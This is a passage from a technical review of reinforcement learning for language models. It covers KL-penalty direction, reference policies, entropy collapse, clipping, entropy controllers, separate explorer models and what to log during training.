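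An easy way to get the correct gradient is to subtract β × K1 from the reward instead. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training was stable, and the models did better than with GRPO's version, both on maths and on science questions outside the training subject. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the gradient wrong and recommends moving the penalty into the reward.

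That advice may not apply to GRPO, which collapsed on all three models Yao and colleagues tested when the penalty was in the reward. Unlike the method Shah and colleagues used, GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and their penalties differ by a few thousandths, dividing produces advantages of around 1, as large as those that normally separate right answers from wrong ones. Yao and colleagues avoid this by computing the advantage from the task reward alone, then subtracting a penalty for the current token and all later ones. The later tokens are included because each token affects everything the model writes after it.

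### Forward or reverse KL

Most papers call KL(policy, reference) "reverse" and KL(reference, policy) "forward", though Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the latter and He and colleagues use "forward" for the former. Reverse KL penalises the policy for writing things the reference rarely writes. Forward KL penalises it for dropping things the reference would write. The best policy under forward KL is

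π(y) = β × ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the correct answer with a reference probability of 0.001, the two penalties give:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |

Forward KL lets a rare correct answer become common even when β is high, but the wrong answers keep a total probability of about β. It would also let an answer that the reference never writes reach a probability of 50 percent at a β of 0.5 and 90 percent at a β of 0.1. Neither direction of KL helps the model find that answer. In this example, changing β under reverse KL matters far more than switching direction at a β of 0.1.

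Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that reverse KL keeps a model near its starting point and that forward KL lets it explore. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and gave them 1,024 attempts per problem on two competitions. Their simpler forward-KL version beat ordinary GRPO in three of four comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 80.0 percent to GRPO's 65.7 on one competition, but 68.8 percent to GRPO's 74.4 on the other. Each competition has about 30 problems, so one problem is worth around 3 percentage points.

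The direction of KL probably doesn't explain these results alone. Deng and colleagues also added an entropy bonus and replaced the reference with the current policy from time to time. Their β was 0.001, which makes exp(1/β) about 10^434, so the reverse-KL optimum permits almost any correct answer the reference could conceivably write. Their "reverse" baseline was also ordinary GRPO, whose KL gradient points in the forward direction. If their program differentiated its own forward-KL estimate the same way, it followed the gradient of half the average squared log ratio between the two models, rather than that of either divergence.

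Two papers from 2026 argue for reverse KL, but only one has results that clearly favour it. Yao and colleagues found that, with their smallest model, reverse KL beat forward KL at pass@16 on five of six tests. They suggest that forward KL keeps the model's choices more random than is useful for maths. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping reverse KL because forward KL can put probability on useless answers. In their results, however, the two were level at pass@1, and forward KL was slightly ahead at pass@256.

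| Work | Attempts per problem | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 1 | Level (reverse 26.6%, forward 26.5%) |
| Yao and colleagues | 16 | Reverse, on five of six tests |
| Lee and colleagues | 256 | Forward (72.7% against 71.4%) |
| Deng and colleagues | 1,024 | Forward, in three of four comparisons |

These papers measured different things. Forward KL looks better when the model has hundreds of attempts, which makes sense if it preserves more of the reference model's variety but makes each attempt less accurate. But the papers also differ in their models, values of β and ways of computing the penalty. A fair test would train the same model with forward KL and with reverse KL, using correct gradients for each and several values of β, and report pass@k for small and large k.

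*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also found forward KL clearly better, but its reference was a modified version of the current policy. The result therefore applies to limiting each update, and doesn't show which direction of KL is better for limiting total distance from the starting point.

### Moving or reshaping the reference

Replacing the reference with the current policy after each round weakens the limit on how far the model can move in total. If training reaches the reverse-KL optimum each time, five rounds with β at 0.5 multiply the odds of the rare correct answer by exp(10), the same as one round with β at 0.1. The answer's probability rises from 0.1 percent to 96 percent, although each round multiplies its odds by only about 7. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the reference, which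 follows the policy more gradually.

He and colleagues keep part of the original anchor. They penalise distance from both the starting model and the current one, which is equivalent to using a single blended reference:

blended reference ∝ (starting model)^α × (current model)^(1 − α)

If training converges, the final policy is the same as under an ordinary penalty with weight α × β, so the total limit is weaker but doesn't disappear. On a test of helpfulness judged by another language model, answers from standard PPO beat the starting model's 81 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 90 percent for two versions with the double penalty. These versions also scored higher on the learned reward at the same KL divergence, so moving further from the starting model doesn't fully explain the gain. The language model's judgements are better evidence than the learned reward, but they don't replace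 human judgement.

Lee and colleagues reshape the reference instead, multiplying its probabilities by a guide q so that the best policy becomes proportional to

q(y) × ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Their best version raises q where the model has many plausible next tokens, which they take as a sign that the reasoning could branch. At positions with entropy H above 1.2, q is 1 + 0.3 × (H − 1.2), and elsewhere it is 1. An entropy of 2.2 gives a q of 1.3, so ten such positions multiply an answer's weight by about 14. The factor is the same for every token possible at a given position, so it favours answers that pass through more high-entropy positions rather than particular unlikely words.

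With this guide, average pass@1 rose from 26.6 to 28.4 percent and pass@256 from 71.4 to 72.9 percent. A random guide made little difference to pass@1, and one that favoured unlikely tokens lowered it. A keyword search found proof by contradiction in about 3 percent of correct solutions, up from under 1 percent. On a model already trained for long reasoning, the guide barely improved on GRPO, and pass@64 stayed slightly below its level before this further training.

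Reshaping the reference is mathematically equivalent to adding a bonus of β × ln q for each token, so it can go wrong in the same way as a novelty bonus. With β at 0.05, as in these experiments, fewer than 80 positions with an entropy of 2.2 would be worth as much as a correct answer, so a model could in principle gain more from rambling than from solving the problem. The higher pass@1 suggests this didn't happen here. The guide also can't help with an answer that the reference gives zero probability. Lee and colleagues suggest training on answers from a stronger model in that case.

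## Keeping a language model's attempts varied during training

Limiting how far a model moves from its reference policy doesn't guarantee that its attempts stay varied. Variety matters because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same question.

### Training on checkable answers

Maths and coding problems suit GRPO because a program can check the result. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a correct final answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and the training program updates the model 16 times before collecting new answers. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not that token helped.

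If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of 16 attempts is mixed, with both right and wrong answers, is almost 100 percent when p is 0.5, but only 15 percent when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A model with zero entropy writes the same answer 16 times, so it never produces a mixed group.

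### Why entropy collapses

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without taking steps to preserve entropy. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The last two thirds of training added less than 7 percent of the gain.

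Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens it rewards. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate rule for a single position in the text. Entropy falls when the following sum over the possible next tokens is positive, and rises when it is negative:

sum of p² × A × L

where p is a token's probability, A is its advantage, and L is ln p minus the average value of ln p under the policy.

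Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. L is then 0.22 for the common token and −1.98 for the rare one. If the common token earns a reward of 1 and the rare one 0, the average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The sum is

0.81 × 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.01 × (−0.9) × (−1.98) = 0.036

and entropy falls. If the rare token earns the reward instead, the advantages are −0.1 and 0.9, the sum is −0.036 and entropy rises. The rule ignores how training on one token affects the others, so the sign is more reliable than the size.

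A good starting model usually gives the better token a higher probability. If the token with probability 0.9 is the right one at nine in ten such positions, the sum averages about 0.029, and entropy falls overall. Some loss of entropy is therefore normal when a good model is trained with rewards.

Entropy falls faster when each batch of data is reused for several updates. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90 percent of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO, a similar method that uses each batch for only one update, lost much less. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared one, two and four updates per batch. More updates raised the reward on the training problems, but improved average accuracy on other maths problems by less than 1 percent and lowered pass@64. Models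 trained on less varied problems also tended to end up with lower entropy.

### Does better performance have to use up entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits accuracy R and entropy H in their runs:

R = b − a × exp(H)

where a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy can't rise above b − a. If entropy starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.05, the model has already made 92 percent of the gain that the curve allows. This suggests that a model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it runs out.

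Jin and colleagues showed that this exchange can be avoided. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model while holding its entropy near the starting level. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and ended above that of the model whose entropy collapsed. The curve therefore describes training without entropy control, and its ceiling need not apply to other training.

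Entropy is also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Across Jin and colleagues' models, its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on a coding test. However, entropy collapse coincided with overconfidence. After GRPO, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed.

### How maximising reward favours one answer

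Collapse can also happen among answers that are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the goal of maximising average reward. For a simple softmax policy that learns in very small steps, the probabilities of two answers i and j change according to

rate of change of ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i × A_i − p_j × A_j.

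If both answers are correct, they earn the same reward and have equal advantages, but the more common one has the larger p, so it becomes even more likely relative to the other. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30 and 10 percent, and the other 60 percent of answers are wrong. By the time the model is right 99 percent of the time, the formula gives the two correct answers probabilities of about 95 and 4 percent. The first has gone from three times as likely as the second to more than 20 times as likely.

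The pull weakens as mistakes disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks with the error rate. Sinha and colleagues go too far when they also argue that collapse occurs whatever entropy regularisation a designer adds. A strong enough entropy bonus or KL penalty changes the objective, and a reverse KL penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded answers. *DAPO* and many later recipes omit the KL penalty, so they lack this protection.

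The proposed remedy divides each attempt's reward by the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, and 12 of 16 attempts give one correct answer while 4 give another, each of the 12 receives 1.33 and each of the 4 receives 4, so both answers receive 16 in total. This reduced the distance from the ideal distribution to about a tenth of GRPO's on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good endpoints, but the reduction was only 29 percent on a four-dimensional grid.

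This method makes an answer's probability proportional to its reward, so a model choosing between answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would still pick the worse one a third of the time. It also adds little variety on a maths problem with one correct result, unless the designer can count different solution methods as different answers.

### Uneven clipping

PPO-style clipping restricts probability increases more for rare tokens than for common ones. With the usual limit of 0.2 in both directions, the training objective offers no gain from raising a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 in one round. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. *DAPO* therefore keeps the lower limit at 0.2 but raises the upper limit to 0.28. The rare token's limit becomes 0.0128, and a token rising to its limit each round goes from 0.001 to 0.85 in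 28 rounds instead of 37.

The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero faster. Jin and colleagues found that raising only the upper limit to 0.28 prevented collapse and increased entropy, while raising only the lower limit to 0.28 caused the worst collapse. With few updates per batch, removing clipping preserved more entropy than the standard limits and didn't make training unstable.

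The effect of uneven clipping on accuracy varies. *DAPO*'s changes together raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 30 to 50 percent on AIME 2024, but uneven clipping contributed only 2 points. The largest gain, 8 points, came from the last change, replacing problems that the model always or never solved. *Recipe*, a guide to Cui and colleagues' method in the verl training software, reports a larger gain from uneven clipping for a model of the same size. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 21.8 to 35.6 percent, though its average over all the tests rose only from 45.8 to 47.2.

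Cui and colleagues' own remedy, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. It scored 36.8 percent on AIME 2024 and 52.2 percent on average, so restraining selected tokens helped more widely than changing the limit for all of them.

### Holding entropy at a target

Uneven clipping doesn't set a target for entropy, so entropy can still fall, or rise too far. A controller measures entropy during training and corrects it, much as soft actor-critic does with its entropy floor. Jin and colleagues used a controller that adds an entropy bonus only when entropy is below the target. The bonus weight rises by a fixed step after each update below the target and falls by the same step after each update above it.

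Petrenko and colleagues offer two controllers that aim for the entropy the model had at the start. ADAPO adjusts the upper clipping limit. If entropy is too low, it multiplies the limit by 1.05, up to 0.32, and if entropy is too high, it multiplies the limit by 0.95, down to 0.2. The other controller, REPO, changes the advantage itself:

new advantage = A − β × L

where β is a weight that the controller adjusts, separate from the KL weight. With β at 0.1, the common token in the earlier example loses 0.02 and the rare one gains 0.20. The version tested, REPO-R, makes the size of this correction depend on the original advantage.

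Both controllers beat the methods they modified on maths and on AppWorld, a test in which agents complete tasks using simulated apps. The benefit was greater on AppWorld. Petrenko and colleagues suggest this is because the starting models had already been trained heavily on competition maths, so they had less left to discover there.

The strongest result came from RLOO, which has no controller. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO and more precise arithmetic completed 79 percent of AppWorld's normal tasks and 71 percent of its harder ones. Developers who can collect fresh answers for every update may therefore have less need for a controller. But reusing answers is faster on large computer systems because the program can write answers and update the model at the same time.

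### Rounding errors that look like collapse

Training software often stores numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. The clip uses the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which the software computes from their rounded logarithms. For a probability near 0.01, the logarithms this format can store are 0.031 apart. A rise from 0.01 to 0.012 changes the logarithm by 0.18, which is fewer than six of these steps.

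When the software converts the logarithms back into a ratio, the exponential function magnifies upward rounding errors slightly more than downward ones. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the computed ratio too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and punished tokens reach the lower one too late, which is the opposite of the effect of *DAPO*'s uneven clipping.

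The average error is only about 0.008 percent for a token with probability near 0.01, so the proof alone doesn't explain a large loss of entropy. The measurements are better evidence. With 16-bit rounding, tokens hit the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often than with full precision. When Petrenko and colleagues computed the ratios in full precision and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, *DAPO*'s entropy rose on AppWorld instead of collapsing. They describe the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The same problem may have caused some of the entropy collapses reported earlier.

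### Why a plain entropy bonus can produce nonsense

A language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, and only a few make sense at most positions. Choosing evenly between two sensible tokens gives an entropy of 0.69, while choosing evenly among all 150,000 gives 11.9. A plain entropy bonus therefore rewards the model much more for spreading probability over nonsensical tokens than for splitting it between two good ones.

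*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the damage grows with the length of the output. If a fraction e of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, the chance of writing T tokens without an invalid one is (1 − e)^T. When e is 0.1 percent, this chance is 60 percent for 512 tokens but under 2 percent for 4,096. The formula is too pessimistic if a model can notice and correct a bad token, but it explains why bonuses that work in short tasks can fail in long ones.

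Their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. On maths problems, small bonuses helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus weight they tried made results worse when the limit was 4,096 or more. In Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, the largest bonus cut accuracy by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens. With a limit of 512, it cut accuracy from 64 percent to zero.

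Trust Region Entropy, their alternative, measures entropy only among plausible tokens, which are either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds at least 99 percent of the probability. If one token has a probability of 0.90, another 0.095, and all the others share 0.005, the bonus encourages the model to balance the first two and gives it no reason to favour the rest. When a single token holds 99 percent, the version based on that threshold has no effect. Both versions beat ordinary PPO and the plain entropy bonus on maths, Countdown and conversation.

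Jin and colleagues' success with a plain bonus doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Their controller switched the bonus off whenever entropy was at or above its starting level, while Huang and colleagues' plain bonus pushed towards randomness throughout training.

### Aiming for a distribution

Some methods specify how the model should spread its probability instead of adding a bonus. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher-temperature version of the current policy as its target. At a temperature of 1.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.19. The training program still samples from the current policy, but in one part of the objective it multiplies each token's reward by the token's target probability divided by its probability under the current policy. In this example, the rare token's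 reward is multiplied by 1.88 and the common token's by 0.90.

They tested whether the benefit comes from unusual samples or from this weighting. Entropy stayed stable when they took ordinary samples and weighted them towards the higher temperature, but collapsed when they sampled at the higher temperature and weighted the results back to the ordinary policy. The weighting therefore controls entropy, though it can't help with a correct answer that the model never samples. Their full method scored about 20 percent higher than GRPO on average over seven tests.

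Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, train the policy to match

old probability × exp(A / η)

where η sets how strongly advantages matter. Once a good answer has gained as much probability as this target allows, training stops pushing it up. In a bandit with 50 options and three separate groups of good ones, this method kept all three groups, while GRPO settled on a single option. Li and Li had set up the two methods to have the same best policy in theory, so the difference came from how training approached it. On six maths tests, their method averaged 40.1 percent, compared with 37.3 for GRPO and 38.5 for KL-Cov. On a coding test, its pass@16 was only 0.7 points above GRPO's.

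### Letting a separate model explore

A novelty bonus can damage a language model in ways that a maths reward doesn't detect. For instance, the model could forget much of what it knows about history and still solve equations. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, October 2026) introduced Exploration-Distillation, which avoids applying the bonus to the model that developers will use.

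A copy of the model, the explorer, trains on

reward for correctness + λ × novelty − penalty for excessive length

where λ is a fixed bonus weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. Novelty counts only if the answer is correct, since otherwise the explorer could earn reward for original nonsense. The novelty score comes from random network distillation, applied to the model's internal activity. A filter then discards answers that are wrong, unfinished or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem, up to 500 per round. A second copy, the student, learns to imitate these answers and then trains with *DAPO*'s method and no novelty bonus. The process can repeat, with each student providing the starting point for the next explorers.

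The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 on five maths tests, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
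| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, full method | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Exploration-Distillation used 300 reinforcement learning updates, the same number as ordinary DAPO, with 200 for the explorers and 100 for the students. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO lowered the maths scores and took the model below its starting level on tests of general ability, but the student avoided that decline.

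The gain depends on both the filter and the student's own training. On AIME 2024, the smallest model scored 52.8 percent after one round, compared with 50.1 for DAPO. Removing either the filter or the final reinforcement learning lowered its score to 49.8. The explorer's answers can also become too varied. As λ rose from 0.75 to 2, they became more varied in wording, but the student's became less varied.

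These results are strong for a small budget, but the students' reinforcement learning used a learning rate a fifth as large as DAPO's, which may account for part of the gain. A longer run with matched learning rates would show how much of the gain comes from the separate explorer.

### When varied wording hides a single strategy

Entropy measures variety in tokens, so a model can reword the same solution and still look varied. This happened with Punjwani and Goldblum's smallest model on AIME 2024. With DAPO, its entropy rose from 0.237 to 0.251, while a measure of how many different approaches it used fell from 0.100 to 0.096. With four times as many updates, entropy rose to 0.265 and the measure of approaches fell to 0.091.

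Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, connect the loss of approaches to a sudden fall in accuracy late in training. They saw this fall in two model families under GRPO, *DAPO* and three other methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They define a strategy as a group of attempts that training pushes up or down together. In their theory, training concentrates probability on one strategy, but a model needs several to solve varied problems, so accuracy eventually collapses. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this if one strategy's lead in reward is large relative to β.

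Their warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI), compares the directions in which different attempts would push the model's output scores:

MEI = ‖v₁ + v₂ + … + v_G‖² / (‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²)

where v_i is the direction for attempt i. The index is about 1 if the directions are unrelated and G if they are identical. Huang, Xu and Li set the alarm at 1.013, based on two models before training. In their runs, the index crossed this level well before accuracy fell. With 16 attempts, 1.013 corresponds to an average correlation of less than 0.001 between directions, so other models may well need their own threshold.

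Mesh Learning, the proposed remedy, uses a second language model to suggest several solution methods for each training problem, then keeps any one method from improving much faster than the rest. It beat the training methods it was compared with by up to 13.4 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the second model's knowledge, since it supplies ideas the trained model might not have had. Under the theory, collapse is likely but not certain, so a long stable run wouldn't refute it.

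### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. Suppose a starting model solves each problem in 5 percent of attempts. After training, it solves 60 percent of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest. The share of problems it solves in a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 5 to 54 percent, but the share it solves at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) has fallen from 96 to 60 percent.

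Punjwani and Goldblum summarise evidence suggesting that training sharpens what a model can already do. An early GRPO paper found that training improved the answer a model gave most often but not pass@k, and a 2025 study found that starting models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts. However, a high pass@k can partly reflect luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

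One reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon or let entropy collapse. Punjwani and Goldblum cite work in which prolonged training did expand the set of problems a model could solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run that used uneven clipping and left out problems the model always or never solved. It reports that the clipping helped preserve entropy.

Another reply is that a model can build new skills by combining old ones. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts. The starting model could already do each step, but it almost never completed the whole solution. Whether training sharpened old skills or taught new ones therefore depends partly on how many attempts count as a fair test of the starting model.

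The 2026 results don't support a single answer. In the table above, ordinary DAPO raised pass@64 for all three models, and longer training raised it further. But these models had already been through other training, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a model trained only to predict text.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, found that the effect of GRPO depends on how the model was prepared. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to complete tasks by typing computer commands. After standard preparation, which teaches a model to imitate an expert's commands, GRPO raised pass@1 from 9.2 to 12.3 percent but lowered pass@16 from 24.7 to 23.6. When the preparation also taught the model to predict what each command would do, GRPO raised pass@1 from 7.9 to 11.0 and pass@16 from 22.5 to 27.0. The first agent's drop in pass@16 is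 within the margin of error, but the pass@16 gap between the two trained agents is better supported. Raising the first agent's temperature to match the second's entropy didn't close that gap.

The second agent also solved three tasks that none of the three prepared models had solved before GRPO. This is suggestive, but each model had only 16 attempts per task. If each could solve a task in 2 percent of attempts, all 48 attempts would fail 38 percent of the time.

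The wording of a request can also hide an ability that a model already has. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) gave a robot policy the instruction "close the microwave", and it picked up a mug instead. Without further training, it succeeded when they told it to push on the door until it shut. Reinforcement learning then made the policy reliable under the original instruction. The skill would have looked new if they had measured pass@k with only that instruction.

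Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and focused mainly on maths problems, with far smaller budgets than leading companies have. Frontier models have since gone well beyond competition maths. "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (Sophie Huiberts, November 2026) describes AI solutions that OpenAI released that month to two major open problems in optimisation. "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (GeekRadar, December 2026) covers an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

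The systems can't have copied these discoveries from their training data, because nobody had solved the problems before. But they don't show whether reinforcement learning created the necessary ability or made an existing one reliable enough to use. Text prediction, longer reasoning, proof-checking tools and large numbers of attempts could all have contributed. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts.

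### What to log during training

Developers should track pass@1 and pass@k on problems outside the training set, because neither training reward nor entropy can replace them. It also helps to measure entropy both on the model's own new attempts and on a fixed set of texts, as Zhang and colleagues did. If entropy changes only on the new attempts, the model may be reaching different situations rather than becoming more or less random.

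| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls fast, pass@1 rises and pass@k falls | The model is concentrating on answers it already preferred | A higher upper clipping limit, an entropy controller or fewer updates per batch |
| Entropy falls while pass@1 and pass@k both rise | Normal learning | Nothing yet |
| Entropy and answer length rise while accuracy falls | Probability is leaking to nonsense or repetition | A smaller bonus, or one limited to plausible tokens |
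| Training reward rises but other scores don't | Overfitting | Fewer updates per batch or more varied problems |
| More groups are entirely right | The problems have become too easy | Harder problems |
| More groups are entirely wrong | The model has nothing to reinforce | Easier problems, different prompts or a separate explorer |
| Tokens hit the upper limit more often in 16-bit than in full precision | Rounding is distorting the clip | Full precision for probabilities and their ratios |
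| Entropy holds steady but the number of solution methods falls | The model is rewording the same approach | Training on several methods per problem |
| MEI rises well above its starting level | Attempts are becoming too similar, and accuracy may soon drop | A pause to check pass@k and solution methods |

Developers should also save copies of the model throughout training, because an earlier copy with a slightly lower score may be a better starting point for further training. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on maths and then on AppWorld, and also in the opposite order. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those that had kept their entropy continued to explore.
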